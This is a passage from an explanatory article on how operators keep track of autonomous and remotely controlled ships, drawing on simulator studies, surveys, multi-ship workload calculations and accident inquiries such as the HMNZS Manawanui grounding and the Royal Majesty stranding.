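The masters found the officer's briefing more helpful than the bridge alarms. Of the 37 who rated their most stressful call, 27 called the officer's handover effective, nine partly effective and one ineffective. For the alarms and automatic messages, the figures were 18, eight and 11. An officer can explain that a ship to starboard isn't answering its radio, or that the steering has felt wrong for ten minutes, while an alarm may only indicate that a limit has been crossed. These ratings may understate the alarms' usefulness, because the alarms may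 have alerted the officer in the first place. But someone taking over from an autonomous system with no officer on watch would have to rely on the system's messages alone, at least at first.

Masters most often named collision avoidance as their most stressful situation, although they must have handled it many times. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that officers may have called the masters too late. A navigation system could cause the same problem by working on an encounter for too long before alerting an operator.

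Some masters also named fire as their most stressful call, but none had mentioned it when asked about the usual reasons for a call. A designer who asks seafarers only about common problems could therefore miss the rare ones that matter most.

All these times are recollections, and people are poor at timing themselves in an emergency. Only 37 masters answered every question, and the invitation spread through companies, associations and word of mouth, so the sample may not be typical. The three minutes also include the walk to the bridge, which the survey did not time separately, so an operator already at a console should need less time. Wróbel and colleagues cite studies that put takeover at around 20 seconds or more for someone already in the control room. Neither figure can be used as a general takeover time for ships.

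### Officers and a drifting compass

In the canal, the hazard was visible and people had instructions to watch the screens. Officers do much worse when a fault develops slowly and they have other work to do. In *An experimental study into the fault recognition of onboard systems*, Chan, Pazouki and Norman (2022) had navigational officers stand realistic simulated watches with paperwork to complete. Few reacted successfully to all the faults.

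A larger study from the same group, *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), tested seafarers with a drifting gyrocompass, which gives the officer and the autopilot the same wrong heading. Thirty qualified officers and 30 cadets with at least a year at sea each kept a 30-minute watch alone in a bridge simulator. The autopilot steered due west. After 12.5 minutes, the compass began to drift and the ship turned to port at one degree per minute, while the display still showed due west. A second gyrocompass showed the true heading.

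An alarm sounded at 25 minutes because the ship had strayed too far from its track. At 12 knots, it would have been about a quarter of a mile off track by then, and about half a mile off by the end. That might not matter in open water, but near a reef it could run a ship aground.

Only 18 of the 60 participants recognised the fault, nine of them before the alarm. The alarm prompted only nine of the remaining 51 to notice it, and the other 42 let the ship drift until the exercise ended. The simulator had been sounding other alarms every five minutes to imitate a real bridge. The fault alarm, at 25 minutes, fit this pattern, so many participants may have taken it for another nuisance alarm.

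The researchers followed what people did at each step:

| Action | Participants out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Recorded a fault in the logbook | 21 |
| Called the master | 18 |
| Switched the autopilot to the working compass | 8 |
| Also asked the engineers to test the steering gear | 3 |

The researchers counted only the last three as having diagnosed the fault. This is strict, because someone who switches to the working compass has arguably already found the cause. Even so, fewer than half of those who recognised the problem switched compasses. Some may have steered back on course by hand, which would correct the heading temporarily but leave the autopilot relying on a faulty compass.

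Before the watch, 30 participants saw a five-minute video about situation awareness, complacency and automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement or other evidence. The other 30 saw a five-minute video about autopilots, radar and electronic charts. Fifteen people in the first group recognised the fault, compared with three in the second. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

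Still, participants watched the videos immediately before the exercise. People who have just been warned about trusting machines too much will probably suspect that a machine is about to fail, and the effect might fade within a week. Everyone watched a video, so the study also can't show how much either video helped compared with no training.

Participants who noticed the compass drift and those who missed it had similar awareness scores and workload ratings. The awareness test, given after the exercise, covered speed, heading, traffic, alarms and faults. Those who missed the drift scored slightly higher on it, but the difference was not significant. A general awareness test can evidently fail to measure whether operators know the fact that matters most, in this case that the compass was wrong.

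The researchers attribute the failures partly to automation bias and complacency. That is plausible, but inattention could have produced the same result, since an officer who never looked at the second compass had no conflicting evidence to dismiss. The amount of paperwork completed did not explain the result, because the people who did the most and those who did the least all missed the fault.

In the drift task, people had 17 and a half minutes to act, and most never did. In the canal task, everyone who had 60 seconds took control. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but extra time helps only if something leads the operator to notice the problem.

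### Misses and needless interventions

Automation bias can lead to a miss, where the operator doesn't intervene even though the software's plan is unsafe. The opposite mistake is to intervene when the plan is safe, as nine robot operators did in the experiment by Dehais and colleagues. Suppose software handles 1,000 encounters and its plan is unsafe in ten. A watchful operator catches nine of the ten, but also intervenes in about 5% of the safe encounters.

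| | Plan is unsafe | Plan is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Operator intervenes | 9 correct interventions | 50 needless interventions (false alarms) |
| Operator does not intervene | 1 miss | 940 correctly left alone |

In this invented example, the operator makes the right choice in 95% of encounters, yet 50 of their 59 interventions are needless because safe plans are so much more common than unsafe ones. If the software improves, an even larger share will be needless. An operator who keeps finding that the software was right may start to intervene less often and miss the rare case in which it is wrong.

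A needless intervention may only delay the ship by a few minutes, but it can also create danger. Suppose another ship is approaching from port and has to give way. The software correctly holds course and speed, and the other ship turns to pass behind. If the operator gets nervous and slows down, the operator's ship may still be in the way when the other arrives.

Operators can miss fewer unsafe plans by becoming more suspicious and intervening more often, but they will also make more needless interventions. To reduce both errors, they have to get better at telling safe plans from unsafe ones. A display that explains the software's plan might help them do that, or it might only make them more willing to leave the software alone.

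The canal scenario and the compass experiment both presented every participant with a real problem, so neither can separate better judgement from suspicion. The video about complacency may have taught people to recognise a fault, or it may have made them more likely to distrust any autopilot. To find out which, researchers would have to include watches in which nothing is wrong, and others in which the software makes a strange but correct manoeuvre, and count how often people intervene unnecessarily.

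## What changes when the operator is ashore or watches several ships?

The masters in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues could look out of the window once they reached the bridge. An operator in a remote operations centre sees and hears only what the ship's equipment picks up and a radio link delivers. The operator may also be watching several ships, which leaves less time to keep up with each.

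### Ship sense

Officers on board feel the ship roll, heave and slam into waves, and they learn how slowly it responds to the rudder. Mariners call the resulting skill "ship sense". *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes how officers combine these sensations with the view and the instruments to keep the ship in "harmony" with its surroundings. An operator ashore can't feel the ship move and has to assemble the same picture from several screens.

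When waves begin to hit the bow harder, an officer on board feels the first slam and may slow down before anything breaks. A display could show an operator ashore how steeply the ship is pitching, but the operator has to be looking at it and know what that angle means for that particular ship. Not feeling the ship move therefore affects comprehension and projection as well as perception.

Engineers also lose useful cues when they work ashore. For *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (2026), Man and Persson, who work for the manufacturer ABB, visited Nordic ferries and shore centres and consulted 44 professionals. Of these, 27 had a background in navigation and 17 in engineering or other technical work. Engineers said that odd noises and smells, such as burning insulation, helped them find faults before any alarm went off. These accounts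 come from people who work on board, and the study did not measure how much later a remote operator would discover the same fault.

Losing ship sense can even narrow the awareness gap between operator and software. An officer aboard who smells burning has information the software lacks. An operator ashore relies on the same sensors as the software, so neither has any sign of trouble until one of those sensors registers the heat.

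### Delay and lost links

Suppose a camera picture takes one second to reach the operator and a steering command takes another second to travel back. A ship doing 12 knots covers about 12 metres in that time, not counting the operator's reaction time. The delay hardly matters in open water, but near a quay, an operator who moves the joystick and sees nothing happen may push it further, making the ship turn too much. Specialists in remote pilotage told Man and Persson that a delay of more than about one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres.

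Delay matters less if the operator sends a new course or waypoint and leaves the steering to an autopilot. In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues describe this as one of the two main methods of remote control, along with direct steering.

A slow link creates its own awareness gap, because the navigation system on board reads its sensors without the link's delay. The ship may already have begun a turn that the operator's screen doesn't yet show. If the link fails altogether, the gap can keep growing. In two minutes without data, a ship doing 12 knots travels 0.4 nautical miles, and another approaching head-on at the same speed comes 0.8 nautical miles closer. An operator whose screen has frozen may keep trusting the last picture unless something marks it as old. Man and Persson saw a connection fail during one of their visits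 to a remote operations centre.

A weak link also limits how much data the ship can send. In *Exploring the Impact of Immersion on Situational Awareness and Trust*, Gregor (2023) imitated an Arctic satellite connection by updating the navigation data in a simulator only once every four seconds. At 12 knots, a ship moves about 25 metres between updates. Gregor cites a 2021 study by Yoshida and colleagues in which lower video quality had no large effect on operators' awareness, so a designer short of bandwidth might reduce video quality first.

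### Rebuilding the view ashore

Kawashima and colleagues studied what remote operators look at when part of their system fails. Three people, only one of them a licensed ship's navigation officer, supervised a simulated 16.5-metre vessel as it followed waypoints automatically. When the screen showing the view ahead failed, the researchers paused the simulation and interviewed the operator. The operator then steered by hand towards the next waypoint until the view came back. A second failure ended the run.

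The researchers called this a modified SAGAT, but they stopped at points they had chosen beforehand, asked open questions and did not score the answers. Their method therefore can't measure how aware the operators were. Eye tracking showed that two of the three operators spent 72% to 92% of their viewing time on the view ahead, while the third spent 30% or less and relied more on the chart and the ship's data. After the first failure, all three looked at the chart more.

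When asked how to stay safe if the view never returned, the operators said they would centre the rudder and stop. That may work for a small boat in calm water, but a large ship takes a long time to stop and can then drift into danger. The simulator also had no view astern, so an operator could easily miss an overtaking ship.

A wider or more lifelike view might replace some of what the operator has lost. Gregor compared three ways of watching an autonomous container ship travel through Arctic ice with three small support craft and a drone: a large television, a curved projection screen with headphones, and a virtual-reality headset. Thirty-nine people, mostly undergraduates, used all three in varying order. Each session lasted about eight minutes and included three awareness questions in the SPAM format.

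The display did not significantly affect how many questions people answered correctly or how quickly they answered them. Average scores were highest with the curved screen, but the test was crude, with only three questions per session. People wearing the headset took more than twice as long to accept a question. Researchers sometimes treat such a delay as a sign of workload, but here it could just reflect the time needed to turn towards the question panel and aim a hand controller at it. Participants rated their workload lowest with the television.

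NTNU, where the canal experiment took place, reports better results from a more elaborate design. Its Prometheus workstation began as a single screen in a van. After seven rounds of design and testing, it had a 225-degree panorama, directional sound, and controls that give physical feedback. NTNU tested it with the small ferry milliAmpere1. *Situation awareness by design*, an article from the Norwegian industry network Ocean Autonomy Cluster, reports that these features "substantially improved" awareness and reduced mental load, but it gives no scores or participant numbers. The designers also changed the view, sound and controls over the same series of prototypes, so it is hard to say how much the panorama contributed.

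### What a centre can add

Moving ashore also has advantages. An operator can go home after a shift and sleep away from the ship's motion. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a master's thesis (Arholm, 2019), describes a proposal by MUNIN, a European Union project on unmanned cargo ships, for a chain of centres around the world. Each centre would work only in daylight, so operators would avoid the night watches that an officer at sea may stand alone.

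A centre can also keep an experienced captain and an engineer on hand for a whole fleet, and an operator can have viewpoints that no officer on board has. Gregor's participants could switch between seven cameras, including one on the drone and others on craft near the ship. But somebody has to choose the right camera, and a colleague who comes to help first has to learn what is going on.

### The MUNIN trials and the six-ship plan

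One of MUNIN's planners recalls in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* that the plan was for one operator to monitor up to six ships "during relaxed conditions". In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) considers it likely that one operator will oversee several ships on long ocean crossings.

Arholm notes that MUNIN's report doesn't explain how the project arrived at six ships per operator, and marks the results as inconclusive. Under the plan, the operator would actively monitor each ship for five minutes, then passively monitor all six for 30. If the operator took the ships in turn, each would get five minutes of close attention an hour. In the other 55 minutes, a ship doing 12 knots would travel 11 nautical miles.

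Man and colleagues ran two-day trials in which four master mariners and a ship's engineer tried out a prototype centre. The operator's workstation had a dashboard for each of six ships. Each dashboard had nine panels, each covering a topic such as sailing and showing a green, yellow or red flag. Another display showed which mode each ship was in. An operator who needed help asked a supervisor, played by a project member, and the supervisor could call in a captain or the engineer. The four mariners took turns as operator and captain.

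The five scenarios were two engine faults, heavy weather, a ship that broke the COLREGs, and a difficult approach to port with a crew coming aboard. Some alarms did not appear when they should have. Operators nearly missed others, and one operator who was busy with several tasks did miss one. "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it," a participant said. Some alarms came too late for a calm response because the designers had set the thresholds badly.

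Asking for help took time as well. When an engine failed, the operator soon realised they needed an engineer. In the collision scenario, the operator, a mariner, expected to solve the problem alone and later admitted, "I called the captain late." There was no rule for when to call. The captain, who was supposed to make the final decision, had not been following the ship and had to work out the traffic from the operator's account and the shared screens while the other ship came closer.

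Man and colleagues conclude that alarms ashore should come earlier than on a bridge and show how a situation is developing. An officer on watch has usually seen some of the build-up, while an operator with six ships may have seen none of it. They base this on observations of and interviews with five people, who used unfinished software that sometimes malfunctioned. They did not score participants' awareness or compare monitoring six ships with monitoring one. Each scenario centred on a single problem, so the trials did not test what happens when two ships need help at once.

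### One, three or six ships

Arholm compared different numbers of ships in a simulator at the research institute MARIN. Thirteen men with some maritime experience, from students to working mariners and port traffic staff, each watched one, three or six ships through four half-hour scenarios. The first was uneventful. The other three each had one incident: another ship broke the COLREGs, a vessel suddenly appeared on the chart, or the rudder failed. The system had no audible alarms.

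| Average result | 1 ship (4 people) | 3 ships (4 people) | 6 ships (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated awareness (lower is better) | 1.82 | 2.55 | 2.61 |
| Self-rated workload (lower is less) | 1.80 | 2.58 | 2.66 |
| Reaction time to the incidents | 37 s | 25 s | 52 s |

Both ratings differed significantly between one ship and six. Reaction times and the closest distances between ships did not differ significantly, though with groups this small only a very large difference would have been significant. People who felt more aware also thought they had performed better, but they did not keep significantly farther from other ships.

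Workload rose a lot from one ship to three but hardly at all from three to six. However, every group faced the same number of incidents, while at sea six ships would probably have about twice as many as three. The result may therefore understate how much workload the last three ships would add.

Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships*, ran two simulator exercises with video gamers as the novices and navigators as the experts. Workload was higher with three ships than with one. Display layout affected how well the navigators understood the situation, and some layouts were especially hard for the gamers. Similarly, people performed worse with three ferries in the canal experiment in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*.

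In *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation* (2023), Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues also tracked where eight navigators and traffic operators looked while supervising three ships. The participants watched a 12-minute recording of the cargo ships crossing the Oslo fjord in haze. They couldn't steer, but said what they would have done. In the six usable eye-tracking recordings, participants spent an average of more than two-thirds of their viewing time on the map.

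That changed when a leisure boat came onto a collision course with one of the ships. All four people whose eye data were still usable looked mainly at that ship's video, and most participants tried to call the boat by radio. The researchers suggest that this may be attention tunnelling, in which a person fixes on one source of information and neglects the rest. The video may not have helped much, because the scenario description lists the boat as visible on the map but not in the ship's camera view.

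Meanwhile, another of the three ships was heading for a dock at 10 knots without slowing down. It hit the dock 57 seconds after the leisure boat turned away, so it must have been about 290 metres away when the first danger ended. The paper doesn't report how many participants noticed in time, but an operator who spent those seconds checking that the first ship was safe would have had little chance of stopping the second.

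### Why the load from several ships is not additive

Suppose that each ship needs the operator's full attention for six minutes an hour, at random times. The work grows in proportion to the number of ships, but the time when two or more need attention at once grows much faster. If p is the share of time that each of n ships needs attention, the share of time with an overlap is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

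| Ships | Attention needed per hour | Time per hour when two or more ships need it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 min | 0 min |
| 3 | 18 min | 1.7 min |
| 6 | 36 min | 6.9 min |

Going from three ships to six doubles the operator's work and quadruples the time when more than one ship needs attention at once. With six ships, the operator averages 24 free minutes an hour, so a manager who looked only at that average might add a seventh.

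The formula also assumes that the ships get into difficulty independently. Six ships in different oceans might, but ferries on the same route meet the same fog and evening rush. Ships that share a satellite link can lose it together, and a fault in one software version can affect every ship that runs it. Alerts then arrive in clusters, and the operator may grow bored in the long quiet periods between them.

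Switching between ships also takes time. Before acting, the operator has to recall or look up where the ship is, what traffic surrounds it, which mode it is in and what the software is set to do next. Suppose this review takes one minute and solving the problem takes two. If two ships raise alerts at the same moment and each problem must be solved within five minutes, the operator needs six minutes for both and finishes the second a minute late. Four of those minutes go to solving the problems and two to reviewing the ships' situations. An operator who leaves the first problem half solved to check on the second ship has to review the first ship's situation again on returning.

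Operators who switch between ships can also mistakenly apply what they know about one ship to another. Mariners and other experts interviewed by Man and Persson repeatedly raised this "carryover effect" as a risk. For example, an operator who has just watched one ship avoid traffic automatically may assume that the next will do the same, even though it is in a mode that only follows its route.

### Alarms, screens and unclear roles on electric ferries

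Companies now planning remote centres seem to have more modest plans than MUNIN did. One ferry operator that Man and Persson visited envisaged two navigators and an engineer for four to six vessels. At another centre, a backup operator takes over monitoring the rest of the fleet when the first is handling a critical event. Participants thought this arrangement could be fragile in a larger fleet. The backup has to build a picture of all the other ships just when something has gone wrong, and a second emergency would leave nobody watching the remaining ships.

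Alarms make this harder. On one hybrid ferry, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. Engineers on another said a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms at once. On board, an engineer can walk over and check the battery. An operator ashore has to check more screens or call the crew. An operator watching four such ferries would also have about four times as many false alarms to deal with.

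One centre had up to 13 screens at a workstation, covering navigation, power, alarms, cameras and communications, and these systems worked in different ways. An operator might therefore have all the necessary information on display and still fail to find it in time. Participants also described automated systems that switched mode during a critical approach without an alarm, so the crew could only react afterwards. Ferries make approaches often because crossings take only 10 to 30 minutes.

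People disagreed about whether the ship or the shore should be in charge. Some navigators wanted the crew on board to keep control of manoeuvring for now, while an engineer at a remote centre wanted the centre to have control from the start and hand it to the ship only when necessary. One company planned to shift responsibility ashore in stages, but had barely defined how control would pass between ship and shore. In an emergency, the captain and the operator ashore could each wait for the other to act, or give conflicting orders.

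These interviews are about work that is still taking shape, and some of the problems are ones people expect to have. Man and Persson did not measure how often unclear roles or false alarms delay a decision.

*Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (Lynch, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, treats the operator and the automation as a team that makes decisions together. Lynch reviewed earlier research and identified seven connected influences on those decisions: decision support, trust, transparency, teamwork, role allocation, accountability and situation awareness. A ferry's operator might see the danger and trust the software's warning, but still hesitate to turn the ship because the captain on board is accountable for the manoeuvre.

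Lynch also listed behaviours for judging how well such a team works, including some for the machine. One is closed-loop communication, in which the receiver confirms each message. This would be especially useful over a slow link, because an operator who orders a turn can't feel the ship begin to respond. If the software confirmed the order at once, the operator would know it had arrived and would be less likely to send it again. Lynch developed these methods for ships and centres that mostly don't exist yet, and used the crash of an uncrewed aircraft as a case study, so evidence from working centres is still needed to show which of the seven influences matter most.

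## What do accidents show?

In a simulator, the researcher chooses the fault and the participants are safe. Accident investigators study working crews who had no warning, and a ship's voyage data recorder sometimes shows, to the second, what those crews said and did.

### HMNZS Manawanui

On the evening of 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy's HMNZS Manawanui was surveying uncharted water off the south coast of Upolu, Samoa. Two azimuth thrusters, propellers on swivelling pods, drove and steered the ship. The officer of the watch could point them by hand or let the autopilot hold a heading. While the autopilot was on, moving the thruster controls did not change the ship's course.

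The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the last minutes from the bridge recorder.

| Time | On the bridge | The ship |
|---|---|---|
| 18:11:25 | Officer steers by hand onto 340°, towards the reef | Both thrusters respond |
| 18:13:08 | Autopilot goes back on | Holds 340° |
| 18:14:47 | Officer orders a turn to starboard | Thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:20 | Electronic chart alarm starts; nobody mentions it | Holds 340° |
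| 18:15:57 | Officer reports "no steering to starboard" | Holds 340° |
| 18:16:43 | Officer orders the thrusters astern at 80% power | Thrusters still push ahead |
| 18:17:20 | Captain arrives | Speeding up |
| 18:17:59 | Captain says to turn instead of going astern | Hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | Crew disengages the autopilot | Thruster control returns |

The autopilot was holding the heading it had been given, but the officer of the watch and the officer supervising him believed that the thrusters had failed. They tried more power, then the bow thruster, then full astern. The thrusters received the extra power but not the new direction, so trying to stop the ship drove it faster towards the reef. The ship covered the last half mile in about three minutes, instead of the roughly five it would have taken at its original 6 knots.

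The captain reached the bridge 39 seconds before the impact. The officer of the watch told her that he had full astern on and the ship wasn't stopping, which he believed. The masters surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues had rated an officer's briefing above the alarms, but a briefing can also pass on a mistake. After the grounding, the crew selected backup control, checked the water astern and sent people to the aft steering compartment, all reasonable responses to a failed thruster. Nearly ten minutes passed before someone raised taking the ship out of autopilot. A voice on the recording then says, "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

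By then the ship had travelled another 365 metres across the reef and become stuck. All 75 people on board abandoned it safely. The ship caught fire, capsized and sank the next day.

The most obvious cue was the mismatch between the thruster angle the officer ordered and the angle he got. But a broken thruster would have produced the same mismatch, so he could tell from it that something was wrong but not what. There were also reasons to suspect the thrusters. A thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand by a day, and about a minute before the failed turn the two officers had been discussing machinery breakdown drills. The Court did not connect either of these with the mistake, so any link between them is a guess.

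The crew could have fixed the fault without diagnosing it correctly. They thought the thruster controls had failed, and the bridge card for that failure begins with switching from autopilot to hand steering, which would have fixed the actual fault.

The Court named three direct causes: the heading towards land, a loss of awareness that the autopilot was on, and the mistaken belief in a thruster failure followed by a failure to use the card. It found no evidence of a power, steering or control failure. It also listed 12 factors that made the accident more likely:

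- Training and experience: the captain and the supervising officer lacked the required endorsement for this ship. The officer of the watch had one, but had not finished the courses for it.
- Hydrographic planning: the person planning the survey was not qualified for the role and produced no written plan.
- Orders, instructions and procedures: some were missing and others contradicted each other.
- Operational risk management: the crew did not sufficiently identify or discuss the risks of the survey.
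- Force generation, meaning the preparation of a ship for its tasks: the ship had not completed a full work-up since entering service.
- Operational release: the Court found no evidence that the navy had approved the ship for surveying.
- Supervision: the supervising officer did not understand the ship well enough to oversee the officer of the watch.
- Violations: among other things, the crew did not comply with the navy's navigation manual.
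- Haste: time pressure affected the survey, and proper planning could have avoided it.
- Leadership: those responsible for readiness, planning and risk assessment did these jobs inadequately.
- Distraction: the officer of the watch said that a question from his supervisor had distracted him.
- Hollowness, the navy's word for unfilled posts: the ship reported 20 personnel deficiencies against a crew of 45.

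The head of the navy described a gap between "work as imagined and work as done" in *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa*, a statement the New Zealand Defence Force issued with the report in April 2025.

These factors explain why the ship was vulnerable better than they explain the mistake itself. According to the Court's reading of the recorder, the bridge team had switched to hand steering for two turns in the 11 minutes before the failed turn, so they knew how to do it. Better training might still have helped once the ship stopped responding, because a well-drilled officer would probably have checked the steering mode first.

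### Royal Majesty

The officers on the cruise ship Royal Majesty had about 33 hours to find their mistake, compared with about three minutes for those on Manawanui. Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 and ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket at 22:25 the next day. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was (*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, 1997).

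Soon after departure, the GPS receiver stopped getting usable satellite positions and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one, the heading and the speed. The receiver chirped for one second, displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high, and marked its data as invalid. The NTSB (1997) explained in a letter about the accident that the autopilot was not programmed to detect that mark and stopped correcting for wind, current and sea. An east-northeasterly wind then pushed the ship off its track at an average of about half a knot.

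As a safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now also using dead reckoning, from the same kinds of heading and speed data, so the two positions drifted away from the ship's true position together and the alarm did not sound.

The officers therefore relied on the same wrong position as the autopilot. The gap in their awareness was about what the system was doing, because they mistakenly believed it was using satellites. Several cues on 10 June could have corrected them.

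| Time | Cue | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 and 18:00 | Position from Loran-C, a separate radio system | Chief officer compared it and recalled a difference of about a mile |
| 18:45 | Radar target near the expected position of the first traffic-lane buoy | Chief officer took it for the buoy, though glare hid it from view |
| About 20:30 | A yellow light, then high red lights, to port | Second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports and did nothing more |
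| By 21:45 | No sign of the second buoy | Second officer told the master he had seen it |
| Soon after 22:10 | Blue and white water dead ahead | Second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing more |

The red lights were probably radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see. At 20:42, a fishing boat tried to radio a cruise ship because the ship was somewhere large cruise ships seldom went, but nobody gave the warning in English. The depth alarm could also have helped. The officers normally set it to sound with less than three metres under the keel, and the ship crossed water that shallow in the hour before the accident. Investigators later found the alarm set to zero, the setting for use in port.

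The second officer explained his false report about the buoy by saying he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He used the faulty position to dismiss the evidence against it. The master visited the bridge twice that evening and checked the ship's progress on the paper chart and the radar map, but the chart and map both relied on the same GPS position. He did not look at the Loran-C, partly because his officers had reported both buoys.

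The officers' experience may also have misled them. In earlier GPS faults they had seen, poor reception made the radar map jump about and usually set off the position alarm. They could reasonably have come to expect obvious signs of a GPS fault, but this one gave almost none.

The NTSB attributed the grounding to overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train its officers adequately, poor design and procedures for the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. It listed weak international standards for training and bridge equipment as contributing factors. The master and all three watch officers were on their first ship with an integrated bridge system, and the second officer had learned it during three weeks of on-the-job training with no exam.

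### The Lake Erie collision

On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motor yacht ran into an uncrewed research craft about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. The craft, a SeaTrac SP-48 almost 16 feet long, belonged to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. The NTSB published its report in October 2026. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) describes the craft's "adapted hold" mode, which returned it to preset waypoints whenever it drifted outside a 150-foot radius but could not assess or avoid traffic.

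*NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) describes a collision between a yacht and an uncrewed surface vessel (USV). A remote pilot was monitoring the USV from home with its navigation cameras switched off. The yacht approached at about 20 knots, an hour before sunset. Its operator had six decades of boating experience but never saw the USV, which had only a foot of hull above the water in three-foot waves. The impact threw him to the deck, causing minor injuries, and the USV was a total loss.

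The software had no information about the yacht, and with the cameras off the pilot seems to have had none either, so this was not the usual awareness gap, in which the two differ. There may still have been a gap if the pilot was relying on the craft to keep itself safe. The press accounts describe how the pilot was monitoring, but they don't report what the pilot believed.

Turning the cameras on might have revealed the danger, but only to someone watching. A yacht doing 20 knots covers about 600 metres a minute, so a pilot who checked the video every five minutes could miss one that started three kilometres away. The pilot would also have needed a way to act. Schuler notes that the craft had no way to warn other boats by sound, and Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, adds that the yacht's operator was not listening to the radio.

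The yacht's electronics were also off, which was legal for a boat of that size. It is unclear how much they would have helped, as the craft's fibreglass hull would probably have reflected little radar energy. The Maritime Executive reports that AIS would have revealed the craft's position, but Schuler reports that investigators thought the radar and AIS typical of local pleasure boats were unlikely to detect it.

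The NTSB concluded that the craft was too hard to see, hear or detect electronically for an area with regular boat traffic, and that passive monitoring was not enough there. It made six recommendations, which Swanson lists by recipient:

| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| US Coast Guard | Set national safety standards for uncrewed vessels, including visibility and collision avoidance |
| US Coast Guard | Put those standards into federal regulations |
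| NOAA | Require its uncrewed craft to be visible enough to other boaters where they operate |
| NOAA | Test whether other boaters can detect them |
| NOAA | Match remote monitoring to each craft's actual autonomy, mode and location |
| SeaTrac | Redesign the SP-48 to be more visible, as far as practicable |

Only the recommendation on remote monitoring deals directly with the operator's awareness. It is useful because a craft that can't avoid traffic needs someone to keep a look-out for it, even if it needs little steering. The Coast Guard may take a while to act on its part. It had been drafting policies on uncrewed vessels since 2020 and still hadn't published them when the NTSB's report came out.

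### Iceni Legend and X18

A second collision between a crewed and an uncrewed vessel is still unexplained. At 12:13 on 19 September 2025, the 22.4-metre Iceni Legend was taking technicians to a turbine in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles off the English coast, when it collided with the uncrewed 4.58-metre X18, which was surveying underwater. The sky was clear and the swell was half a metre. Iceni Legend took on water through its damaged port bow but returned to port unaided, and none of the six people on board was hurt. X18 sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck.

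These facts come from the *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) by the MAIB, Britain's marine accident investigator. The report gives no causes. Investigators considered the conditions, whether the vessels could see and communicate with each other, and the regulations for uncrewed vessels. In September 2026 they had finished investigating and were drafting the full report, which still needed a 30-day consultation. The interim report does not describe what X18's software was doing or what its remote operator could see, so the collision can't yet count as evidence for or against an awareness gap.

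### Problems with learning from accidents

Investigators usually start work after something has gone wrong. They don't open an inquiry when an officer orders a turn, gets no response, notices that the autopilot is on and switches it off. Accident reports can therefore show that a gap in situation awareness can sink a ship, but not how often gaps occur or what share of them do harm. Many ships probably also sail safely with unfilled posts or incomplete procedures. Without examining those ships, investigators can't measure how much each of these contributing factors raises the risk.

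Hindsight also makes the cues look clearer than they were. A reader who knows that Royal Majesty hit a shoal will see the yellow light as a warning, but the officers had to weigh it against a radar target that had appeared at the time, bearing and distance they expected, and a map that put the ship on its track. The cues were spread over more than five hours and several people. The chief officer did not tell the second officer, who relieved him, that he had failed to confirm the first buoy by eye. The second officer was still wrong to report a buoy that he hadn't seen, even judged by what he knew at the time.

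Witnesses can be mistaken or have reasons to protect themselves. The chief officer's account of the Loran-C checks is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. If the ship had drifted steadily, the GPS would already have been about 14 miles out at 17:00, not one mile. Recorders are more reliable, but investigators still have to interpret their data. The Court used the movement of Manawanui's thrusters to work out when the ship was in autopilot.

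Both investigations also reached conclusions about what was probable. The New Zealand Defence Force's Court made a finding when it thought something was more likely than not. It avoided looking for a single root cause because that could have drawn attention away from how the factors interacted.

Dekker and Hollnagel object that terms like the Court's "a loss of awareness" rename an error without explaining it. The objection is partly met here because the officer was recorded reporting "no steering to starboard" two minutes before the grounding, which is evidence of his mistaken belief that doesn't depend on the outcome. Why he forgot about the autopilot is still unexplained.

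Stress is even harder to reconstruct after an accident. Investigators can ask about sleep and alcohol, and the Court ruled out fatigue as a factor in the grounding, but nobody on either bridge had their heart rate monitored. When the supervising officer on Manawanui asked whether he was turning as well, the officer of the watch replied, "no, I'm trying to save the Ship". He was surely under stress by then, and he had already noticed that the ship wasn't responding, which fits the idea that a gap causes stress once the operator starts to discover it. But a ship heading for a reef would frighten anyone, with or without a gap, and the recording can't show whether stress kept him from thinking of the autopilot.

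Researchers can avoid some of these problems by turning an accident into an experiment, as Ronca and colleagues did with the Dover Strait collision. For example, officers who don't know the outcome could go through Manawanui's last five minutes in a simulator, half with a prominent autopilot warning and half without.

### Autopilots and autonomous planners

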